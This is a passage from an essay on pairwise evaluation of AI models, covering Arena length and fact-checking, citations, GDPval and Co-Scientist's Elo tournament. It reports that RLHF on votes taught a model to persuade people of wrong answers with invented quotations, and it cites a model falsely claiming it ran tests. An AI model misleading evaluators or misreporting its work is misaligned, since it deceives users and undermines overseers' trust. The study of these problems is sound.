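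The second round offers some evidence that voters can have good reasons to prefer longer answers. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first round, when its median answer was 61 tokens. In the second round its median was 508 tokens, and it went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35, even after the adjustment for length. If the adjustment had fully removed the effect of length, longer answers alone couldn't have narrowed the gap. Many of the early answers were probably too short to be useful, though the extra training may have improved the chatbot in other ways. The median for Astra's chatbot fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the chatbot kept its place in the ranking.

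### Judges who have to give reasons

In RSI Arena's first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no preference for longer answers. In that study, models play characters in social situations. In one scene, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets Jamie, a former colleague who has been working weekends because of a reorganisation. Each model writes Alex's next reply and his thoughts about the situation.

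Paid, trained judges compare the replies using written criteria. For example, a reply loses credit for facts that don't fit the scene, and a character described as timid has to stay timid. Judges must also give reasons based on what the replies contain, and may not give vague comments such as "clearer" or "more thorough". At least three people judge each pair, and the majority decides. The longer reply won 51.05% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect.

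This suggests that task design can prevent a length bias that an arena would otherwise have to adjust for. But short replies also give judges less length to react to. In RSI Arena, the longer answer won only 57% of the votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, compared with 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Wang and colleagues used short replies, trained judges, written criteria and required reasons together, so we can't tell from their result how much each contributed. Asking only some of an ordinary arena's voters to give a reason would test the effect of that requirement separately.

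## Factual accuracy: what voters cannot see

Style control adjusts for how an answer looks, but a short, plain answer can still be wrong. In one Arena battle, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has 117. People often ask such questions because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily judge whether a reply is true.

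### Wrong answers that win votes

The cake pans are an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data and so has a commercial reason to criticise free public votes. It says it disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes, which is about the rate we'd expect if either side had picked winners at random. Other checks have found much better agreement. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied votes on models that can search the web. In a sample of 100, experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. Surge AI's figure is probably too pessimistic, but its examples show that a false answer can win.

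*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations. In most of them, users asked for things like recipes, travel tips or emotional support, and only 12 responses contained factual claims. Nine of those had at least one error, usually a plausible one, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up, but few people know enough about a subject to do that.

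### Arena's fact-checkers

On 14 July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. It covers Search Arena and Text Arena, the main chatbot ranking, but visitors have to switch it on.

Arena picks battles at random and splits each answer into claims. It keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as a claim about the president's age but not one about whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrects these estimates using claims that have already been verified, so that about 80% of the claims rated 0.8 should be true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle on factual accuracy.

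In a letter about lending money to a brother, the agents could check a statement about the law on loan contracts, but not the advice to refuse the loan. They also can't check what a model says about its own work, and the ranking doesn't cover such claims. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it ran all the tests when it ran none.

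### Combining facts with votes

A narrow win on facts counts for less than a clear one. If t_A and t_B are the two answers' average truth probabilities, the result for answer A is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/T))

A result of 1 is a complete win and 0.5 is a tie. The constant T determines how much a given gap affects the result, and Arena chose it so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If T were 0.2, an answer averaging 0.95 would get a result of 0.62 against one averaging 0.85.

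The combined model then looks for the ratings that minimise

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts

Each L measures how badly the ratings predict one kind of result. The weight given to facts, w, ranges from 0, where only votes count, to 1, where only facts count, and defaults to 0.25. There is also a small penalty for extreme ratings.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B but averages 0.40 on facts. If we ignore the small penalty, A wins 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 55% of the time in the combined model, so its lead shrinks from 70 points to 35. A's factual average would have to be as low as 0.20 to erase the lead. Arena expects the default weight to keep inaccurate models from the top of the leaderboard, but a popular model can be moderately less accurate than its rivals and still rank above them.

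Some answers make no checkable claims, and Arena has separate rules for them:

| Answers with checkable claims | Result on facts |
|---|---|
| Both | Depends on the gap between the averages |
| One, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | That answer loses |
| Neither | None, and only the vote counts |

When answers are compared only on factual accuracy, a model that never makes a claim can't lose, because it ties with truthful answers and beats false ones. Arena relies on the human votes to penalise such a model for being useless.

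### Which models rise and fall

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Share of claims that are true | 87% | 89% |

Even at these shares, errors add up over a whole answer. If each claim independently has an 87% chance of being true, an answer with five claims has about a 50% chance of containing at least one false one (1 − 0.87⁵). The real figure may be lower, because errors probably cluster in answers to hard questions. Arena describes its checking as "very pedantic", so some of the errors may be trivial.

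Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference ratings and their factuality ratings. Refusing to answer avoids errors but loses votes, while a long answer full of facts may win votes and contain more mistakes.

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. When two measures are weakly correlated, the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other, so this drop doesn't mean that pleasing voters makes a model less accurate. If the correlation were 0.2, we would expect a model two standard deviations above average in votes to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on facts.

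OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained points or stayed level as factual accuracy counted for more, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lost points or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open models also fell, with Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 among the exceptions.

Newer models weren't always more accurate. OpenAI was the only developer whose flagship models improved steadily in factual accuracy, and the Gemini 2.5 series was still Google's most accurate. Grok 4.1 was much less accurate than Grok 4, though later versions recovered some of the loss. These results are from July, before the release of the Gemini 4 models and Claude Opus 5.5 that were near the top of the leaderboard in November.

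Arena is also judging its own product, since it collects the votes, runs the fact-checkers and chose the 25% weight. Its announcement includes a sample of the claims, but an independent check of a larger sample would be stronger evidence that the agents' verdicts are right.

### A gap between two averages

The factuality result is itself a comparison, so it depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. An answer that averages 0.50 against one that averages 0.40 gets the same result as an answer that averages 0.95 against 0.85, because the gap is 0.10 both times. Yet whichever answer wins, about half of what the user reads is false in the first battle, compared with about a tenth in the second. Readers therefore can't tell from the ratings whether two models are both accurate or both inaccurate, just as they couldn't tell which pair of chatbots was above the pass mark.

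The rules for answers without claims are a partial exception. If only one answer makes claims, its result depends on whether those claims are true overall, which is an absolute test. But that result then counts toward the same relative rating as every other result.

The absolute figure is the share of claims that are true. Publishing it beside each model's rating would show readers how often each model's claims are wrong, as well as which model is wrong less often. Readers would still need to interpret it carefully, because it counts every claim equally. A letter with nine true but obvious statements and one false statement about the deadline for reclaiming a loan would score 90%. A model could also raise its share by making only safe claims. Accuracy also depends on the subject, and Arena found models largely accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions.

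### What judges go by when they don't check

Citations are meant to help readers check an answer, but they can also make it look trustworthy to someone who never opens them. Miroyan and colleagues analysed about 12,000 public votes from Search Arena. For roughly 800 conversations, they also had a language model read the cited web pages and decide whether each page supported the claim citing it.

*SciArena* reports a similar analysis of votes by 102 researchers, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Two experts judging the same answers agreed 82% of the time. Both studies estimated the effects in the same way as style control, so the table shows them in rating points for a difference of one standard deviation.

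| Feature of an answer | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | +36 | +7 |
| More citations that support the claim | +50 | +27 |
| More citations that don't support it | +47 | −27 |
| Greater length | +58 | +24 |

The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while the researchers penalised irrelevant citations. The figures in the third row aren't exactly comparable, because SciArena's also includes citations that contradict the claim, which had no clear effect in Search Arena. Expertise probably explains some of the difference between the two groups, but they also asked different questions, and SciArena removes formatting from its answers.

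*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at experts. It used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and 169 from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), in which PhD-level annotators judged answers from two models. The judges in both datasets could open the cited sources. Hou and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. For SciArena, they also controlled for the type of question and which models wrote the answers.

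One of the features is citation diversity, which measures how evenly an answer draws on different sources:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2. If three of the four go to the same paper, the diversity drops to 0.81.

The table shows how many percentage points a difference of one standard deviation adds to an answer's chance of winning, with 95% margins in brackets.

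| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |
| Mismatched references | – | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |

Experts preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. With the range of sources held constant, extra citations are often repeat citations of the same papers, so the experts may have disliked the repetition. This could also explain why the number of citations had a slightly positive effect in SciArena's own analysis, which didn't separate the number of citations from the range of sources.

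A mismatched reference is a citation such as [7] with no entry 7 in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. Penalising these mismatches is sensible, but readers can spot them without opening a paper or checking any facts. Hou and colleagues also stress that these results are correlations. None of the features measures whether an answer is true.

Length had a large effect in ResearchQA, which suggests that expertise alone doesn't keep annotators from preferring long answers. But these annotators also rated how well each answer covered a list of expected points. This may have led them to value coverage, and longer answers usually cover more.

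Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open language models, which couldn't open the sources. None clearly penalised mismatched references. In a further test, the researchers changed the publication years in one answer's reference list. False but possible years lowered the judges' preference for the answer more than future years did, although a reader could reject a future year at a glance.

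Yifei and colleagues also provide an absolute measure, the share of expected points that an answer covers. The best system beat the next best in 82% of comparisons scored by an automatic judge. Yet that system covered only 75% of the expected points and fully met fewer than 11% of the requirements to cite a particular paper. Someone who saw only the 82% would probably have expected more complete answers.

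### People persuaded by wrong answers

If votes can reward false answers, training a model to win votes might make it better at misleading people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In one of their three experiments, the training signal came from Chatbot Arena votes. The model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide whether it was right. They could see the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too much to read properly in that time.

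Training raised the share of answers that people accepted by 9.4 percentage points but barely made the answers more accurate. People accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. With a training signal designed for this task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In an experiment on computer programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

In one example, the trained model argued for a wrong answer about academic publishing and backed it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator accepted the answer, citing the statistics as the reason.

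Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026) later examined the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the passages at all. The model being trained could therefore learn to sound convincing but had little chance to learn to be right. When Fluri and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

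They reran only the experiment based on Arena votes, not the tests with people. In a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team defends cutting the passages as common practice and says that withholding them from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on votes makes models misleading. It matters less for the finding that people accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, because they did so however the model had learned to write them. They also judged one answer at a time, so replacing comparisons with separate verdicts wouldn't have solved the problem, and evaluators would still need the time and the means to check the answers.

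### Preference and accuracy as separate goods

Defenders of voting can reply that it was never meant to measure accuracy. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that arena rankings measure preference and don't directly measure truth, and that compar:IA describes its own ranking this way. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one, since only the person who asked knows what they wanted.

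The reply is right about many conversations. Someone who wants a recipe or sympathy isn't making a mistake by choosing the answer they like. Even when facts matter, accuracy isn't the only thing that counts. Arena's own example compares a helpful answer with many claims, 90% of them true, with a short one that is entirely true but says very little. Most people would reasonably choose the first. The 25% weight is a judgement about this trade-off, and visitors can't yet change it.

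But the person asking about cake pans presumably wanted to know whether the cake would fit. If so, a vote for the wrong answer comes from a mistaken belief that it meets that need. Voters may knowingly accept a few errors in exchange for a more useful answer, or they may not notice the errors. The votes look the same in both cases, and the weak correlation between preference and factuality fits either explanation.

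An arena could test whether voters more often miss factual errors or knowingly accept them by showing a fact-check to a random half of voters before they choose. If these voters voted much like the other half, most voters would seem to be accepting the errors knowingly. If they chose inaccurate answers less often, many votes cast without the fact-check would be mistakes by the voters' own standards.

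## GDPval: comparing AI work with a professional's

Arena's voters often choose between answers on subjects they know little about. In OpenAI's GDPval test, the judges work in the occupation being tested and spend more than an hour on each comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and order clerks. The occupations come from nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes a human expert about seven hours. The results below come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

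### A reservation guide for a golf club

A conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval* (2026), shows one public task, set at a private golf club in Hawaii. A concierge has to write a guide for colleagues on booking stays for people who are buying or building a home on the property. The guide must be a PDF that covers every step, includes screenshots, looks professionally branded and works both in print and on screen. The task comes with two Word files, one with the steps and one with the screenshots.

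An experienced concierge wrote this brief and also produced a guide. Reviewers, including another concierge, checked that the task was realistic and that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the files provided. The model writes its own guide from the same brief and files but can't ask questions. Another concierge then receives the brief, the files and both guides without being told who made which, picks the better one or declares a tie, and explains the choice in writing.

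For the main results, each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. Across the 220 tasks, each model received 1,980 verdicts, which took at least 2,000 hours of expert work.

The concierge who compares the guides can check them against the Word file. A step that is in the file but missing from a guide is an error, much like a missing word in a translation. The concierge has no similar way to check whether a guide is easy to follow.

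### What a human opponent adds

Comparing chatbots with a human professional can distinguish the two pairs in the earlier example, which got the same ratings although one pair was far better. Against a professional whose work is worth 80 out of 100, the weak pair would win 3% and 5% of their comparisons, while the strong pair would win 50% and 64%.

The professional's work is therefore an anchor, like the old scripts in school assessments. But each task has its own anchor, made by one person, and nobody has agreed on how good it is. If the concierge wrote the guide in a hurry, every model could easily beat it. A model that matches the anchor has done as well as one experienced person did, which may be more or less than an employer needs.

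The figure OpenAI usually quotes also counts ties as wins for the model. Suppose experts prefer the model's work in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human's in 50 and call 10 a tie. The model scores 50%, although it lost more often than it won. Counting each tie as half a win would give 45%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties.

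### From 47.6% to 84.9%

The best of the first seven models was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| 2026, conference poster | Best model at the time | about 74% |
| 2026, GPT-5.5 launch | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

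Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, gives the December figure and calls it a win rate, though it probably includes ties like the others. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues still describe the best models as "approaching" experts, although the figure on the poster from the same conference already put them past that point.

The last figure is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which also gives 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 82.3% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If OpenAI again collected nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, the margin of error on the 84.9% would be between about 1.6 points, if the verdicts were fully independent, and 4.7 points, if all nine verdicts on a task always agreed. The order of the top few models is therefore uncertain, but they are clearly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

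OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, lists other tests of professional work but not GDPval. A human opponent becomes less useful as models improve, because when a model wins 85% of the time, a comparison yields only about half as much statistical information as one between equals. The briefs have also been public since 2025, so developers could have used them to prepare their models.

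A score of 84.9% also applies only to clearly described tasks. In one experiment, the researchers cut the briefs to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### How often experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

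1 − |H₁ − H₂|

GDPval scores agreement between two experts as 100% if they pick the same winner and 50% if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. By this measure, experts averaged 71% agreement with each other and 66% with an automated grader based on GPT-5.

Both agreement figures are less impressive than they seem, even though the five-point gap between them makes the grader look almost as good as an expert. A judge who called every comparison a tie would score 50% against experts who always named a winner. Agreement was higher for weak models, and chance alone could produce much of that. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so two experts who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree 0.125² + 0.875² = 78% of the time.

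The automated grader agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own responses, and still recommend human graders.

Random errors pull win rates towards 50%, so they would have made models look slightly better in 2025, when professionals usually won, and would make them look slightly worse now. But experts may also disagree without either making an error, because they want different things from a reservation guide.

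### Judging the losing work by itself

A loss can mean that the model's work was nearly as good as the professional's or that it was dangerous. To find out which was more common, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts in the same occupations sort GPT-5's losing work into four categories. The last column of the table assumes that GPT-5 loses 61 of 100 comparisons, in line with the 39.0% win rate in the paper.

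| Verdict on the losing work | Share of ratings | Number per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the human's work after all | 23% | 14 |
| Acceptable but subpar | about 48% | 29 |
| Bad and not fit for use | about 26% | 16 |
| Catastrophic | about 3% | 2 |

"Acceptable but subpar" was the most common verdict. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. Catastrophic work is work that would do harm in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud. The 23% reversal rate is roughly what we'd expect from the experts' ordinary disagreement.

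If every winning piece was usable, about 82 of every 100 pieces of GPT-5's work were usable, although only 39 won. But the experts applied this scale only to the losing work, so GPT-5 could have won some comparisons with unusable work because the professional's was even worse. Two models with the same win rate could also differ greatly in how often their losses are catastrophic.

The choice of threshold also matters for the paper's estimate of costs. In the simplest scenario, a professional has the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task again if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

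M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, H the cost of a professional doing the task, and w the model's win rate. For GPT-5, M is about $1, R is $86 and H is $361, so the expected cost is 1 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 = $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper than having the professional do the task. GPT-5 would be 474 times cheaper if we ignored review and repeated work.

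Under the formula, work is good enough only if it beats the professional's. If a company instead used any acceptable work, and the rough figure of 82% is right, it would redo only 18% of tasks. The expected cost would fall to $152, less than half the cost of a professional.

The estimate may also be too optimistic because it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some jobs. At $307, the saving is $54 per task. If about 1.8% of GPT-5's work is catastrophic and the reviewer misses all of it, an average cost of $3,000 per mistake would cancel the saving. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge ignoring that the human's work might be undesirable too. A company that has to check and redo its professionals' work pays more than $361 for a usable result, which would increase the saving from using the model.

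### Layout, file types and giveaways

The models did much better against professionals when the work was a formatted document. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives win rates from a chart in the paper:

| Type of file | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also had win rates of 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint presentations. According to The Decoder, layout and visual design probably influenced the experts, and models lose this advantage in plain text. This is plausible, since longer answers and answers with bold text win more often in public votes. However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so those tasks may also be harder for models in other ways.

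The experts' written reasons give some idea of why they marked the models' work down. Patwardhan and colleagues had a language model sort these reasons into categories. The table adds up their detailed figures to show each kind of fault as a share of all the work each model produced.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
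| Missing files or content, or wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Factual errors were rare, but the count includes only errors that experts noticed and gave as a reason for their preference. The faults in the table add up to about 15% of Claude's work, while Claude lost 52% of its comparisons, so experts must often have preferred the human's work for reasons the table doesn't cover. In these figures, GPT-5 failed to follow instructions slightly more often than Claude did, although the paper singles out GPT-5 for following them well.

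Some of GPT-5's faults were easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The new instructions also included checking that the work was correct, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

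Marking down such faults isn't bias, because staff at the golf club can't follow a guide with black squares over the instructions.

The experts may also have recognised which work came from AI. The researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. On Arena, recognising a model can only help or hurt it against another model, but in GDPval an expert who dislikes AI, or is impressed by it, could shift the result of the whole test. Patwardhan and colleagues don't estimate how often this happened.

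### Models against models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the same 220 tasks in GDPval-AA, a cheaper test in which AI judges compare the work of different models. In the first version, two models did the same task and Gemini 3 Pro picked the better result or declared a tie, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. GPT-5.2 led with 1428 Elo points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399. A 29-point lead means that GPT-5.2 should win about 54% of the comparisons between them that don't end in a tie, but it doesn't show how either model would do against a professional.

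The second version, from June 2026, brought the professionals back as a reference point. It set human experts' work at roughly 1000 points and replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of three models, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. If AI judges also compared the human work with the models', the reference point depended on the judges' preferences. Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, criticised the reliance on AI judges and the unclear human rating.

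Artificial Analysis re-anchored the scale in September, and the current version gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1600 points (*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, 2026). In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 ± 26, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 ± 25 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856 ± 27. Opus 5.5's work should therefore beat DeepSeek's about 82% of the time, but its lead over the next two models is well within the margin of error.

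The new anchor fixes only the position of a model, so we can't assume that human work is still at 1000. If it were, Opus 5.5 would win more than 99% of its decisive comparisons with professionals. A ranking of models still works when they all beat professionals easily, as Patwardhan and colleagues noted when they suggested that stronger models could one day replace the human opponent. But a score of 1866 would look the same whether every model's reservation guide was excellent or every one left out a step.

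### AA-Briefcase: three verdicts instead of one

Artificial Analysis addressed this problem in another test by combining comparison with pass-or-fail checks. Its *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks from four simulated projects, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Models have to find what they need among nearly 2,000 files, including thousands of emails and Slack messages that sometimes contradict one another.

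AI judges check each piece of work against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail requirements such as using the right evidence and reaching the right conclusion. They then compare it with another model's work twice, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The company says this exposes work that looks polished but is wrong.

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined rating, but it met every rubric requirement on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. Meeting every requirement is a strict standard, and some of these failures may be minor, but the stronger models also failed many individual checks. They passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the brief and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

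The separate ratings also show when a new model improves in one way and gets worse in another. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra met more rubric requirements than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced better analysis. But Astra rated lower on presentation, where Sol still led all models. Overall, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA.

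Worse presentation could have caused the drop on GDPval-AA, where a single verdict covers every aspect of the work. Another possible cause, according to Artificial Analysis, is that Astra did less work. It took 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for its predecessor.

Checking how files look seems to improve their presentation, as it did for GPT-5. At the June launch, the two models with the highest presentation ratings, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, looked at images of their work an average of 21 and 12 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. This is only a correlation, since stronger models may be better at both checking and presentation.

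The two tests also rank current models differently. The table uses the November ratings from GDPval-AA and those from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. Each setting of a model has its own place in the rankings.

| Model, at its highest setting | GDPval-AA | Place | AA-Briefcase | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | 1 | 1796 | 2 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | 2 | 1729 | 7 |
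| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 3 | 1672 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | 4 | 1811 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | 6 | 1781 | 3 |

Points aren't comparable across the two tests because AA-Briefcase uses a different anchor, GPT-5.5 at 1000 points, so the rankings are more informative. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 18 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on GDPval-AA and 139 behind it on AA-Briefcase. The rubric may explain some of this reversal, but so may the longer projects or AA-Briefcase's private tasks, which developers can't practise on.

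The choice of judges could also affect the ranking. For each comparison in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis picks one of three judges, which are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This limits the influence of any one judge. But if every judge favours its own company's models, those three companies still have an advantage over Meta and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, which have no judge.

Judges using the rubric see only the submitted work, not the sources it cites, and are instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed. An invented citation could therefore pass, unless it leads to a conclusion that counts as wrong under the rubric.

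The combined AA-Briefcase rating also loses some of the information the rubric adds. To put everything on one scale, Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into imaginary matches between models and calculates Elo ratings from them. If the model that passes more checks wins the match, a win by three checks out of ten to two counts the same as a win by nine to eight. A client would probably reject both models' work in the first match and might accept either's in the second, so the pass rates are more useful to the client than the combined rating.

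## Research ideas: comparing before anyone knows the result

The experts in GDPval judged finished work, but someone choosing between two research ideas has to decide before the work exists. There is no reference answer yet, but a laboratory may later provide one by carrying out both ideas and seeing which does better. Researchers can then check whether a judge picked the right idea, which they can't do for letters of advice.

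### Co-Scientist's tournament

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that work together to propose research hypotheses. A scientist types in a goal, such as finding approved drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. One agent writes hypotheses, another reviews them using web search, and a third runs a tournament among them.

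Each new hypothesis starts with 1200 Elo points, and an LLM judge compares hypotheses two at a time. The judge compares those near the top of the ranking by simulating a debate between scientists over several turns, and compares the rest in a single turn. The debate takes more computing, but in tests it almost removed the judge's bias towards the second hypothesis it saw.

Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. The new versions compete against the old ones instead of replacing them, so a bad revision can't push out a good original. At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list.

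### Known answers, expert opinion and laboratory tests

Gottweis and colleagues first tested the Elo ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. They gave Co-Scientist each question as if it were a research goal. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. The judge can evidently recognise a good argument when the answer is already known, but an argument alone may not settle whether an untested drug will kill cancer cells.

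Experts then ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 open research goals, without knowing which system wrote which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the top. If there are no ties, the mean rank across the four systems must be 2.5, so Co-Scientist was only 0.14 better than the mean. Chance alone would typically move an average of 11 ranks by about 0.34. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

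The laboratory results are more impressive:

| What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Five drugs that experts picked from the 30 top-ranked for AML | Three inhibited AML cells, two had little or no effect |
| Three drugs with no earlier evidence for AML | One inhibited AML cells, two had little effect |
| Seven drug combinations for AML | Five worked better together in one cell line, three in another |
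| Three targets for treating liver fibrosis | Drugs against two of them worked in lab-grown liver tissue |

Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species also matched a discovery that a laboratory had made but not yet published.

Success in cell culture is an early step. KIRA6, the one success in the second row, was 18 times as potent against one line of AML cells as against the non-AML control cells, but two other AML lines were less sensitive to it than the control. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first row, had shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated AML patients, though Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment.

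These results show that Co-Scientist can come up with useful ideas. They are much weaker evidence that the tournament ranks ideas well, because experts chose from the top-ranked candidates and nobody tested the bottom of the list. Four of the eight single drugs worked. If four of eight low-ranked drugs would also have worked, the ranking added nothing, and only testing some low-ranked drugs could rule that out.

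### Why a rising Elo need not mean better hypotheses

Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses had higher Elo ratings than its earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign of improving quality, but they warn that the system rates its own hypotheses and that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth.

An Elo rating also depends on the competition. A hypothesis can gain points when weak ones join, just as a chatbot's rating can fall when a stronger chatbot joins. If the average stays at 1200, a hypothesis 200 points stronger than each of its rivals settles at 1300 with one rival and at 1380 with nine.

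This can't explain why later hypotheses outrank earlier ones in the same tournament. They probably do win more of the judge's comparisons, but the system learns from the judge. One agent summarises the patterns in the debates and reviews, and the system adds that summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round. Later hypotheses should therefore have more of whatever the judge rewards, so the ratings would rise whether it rewards only sound reasoning or also detail or confident wording.

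### Choosing the idea that will work

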